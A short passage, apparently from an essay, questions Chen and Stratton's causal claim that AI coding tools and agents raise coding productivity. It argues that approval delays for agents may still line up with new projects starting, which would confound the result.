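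Chen and Stratton write that both kinds of tool "increase coding productivity", which is a causal claim. They have some reason to be more confident, because approval delays make a company's adoption date less likely to coincide with the start of a particular project. But a company that plans ahead might buy an agent in January for a big product it will start building in June. If approval also takes until June, the extra code from the new project will appear at the same time as the agent.
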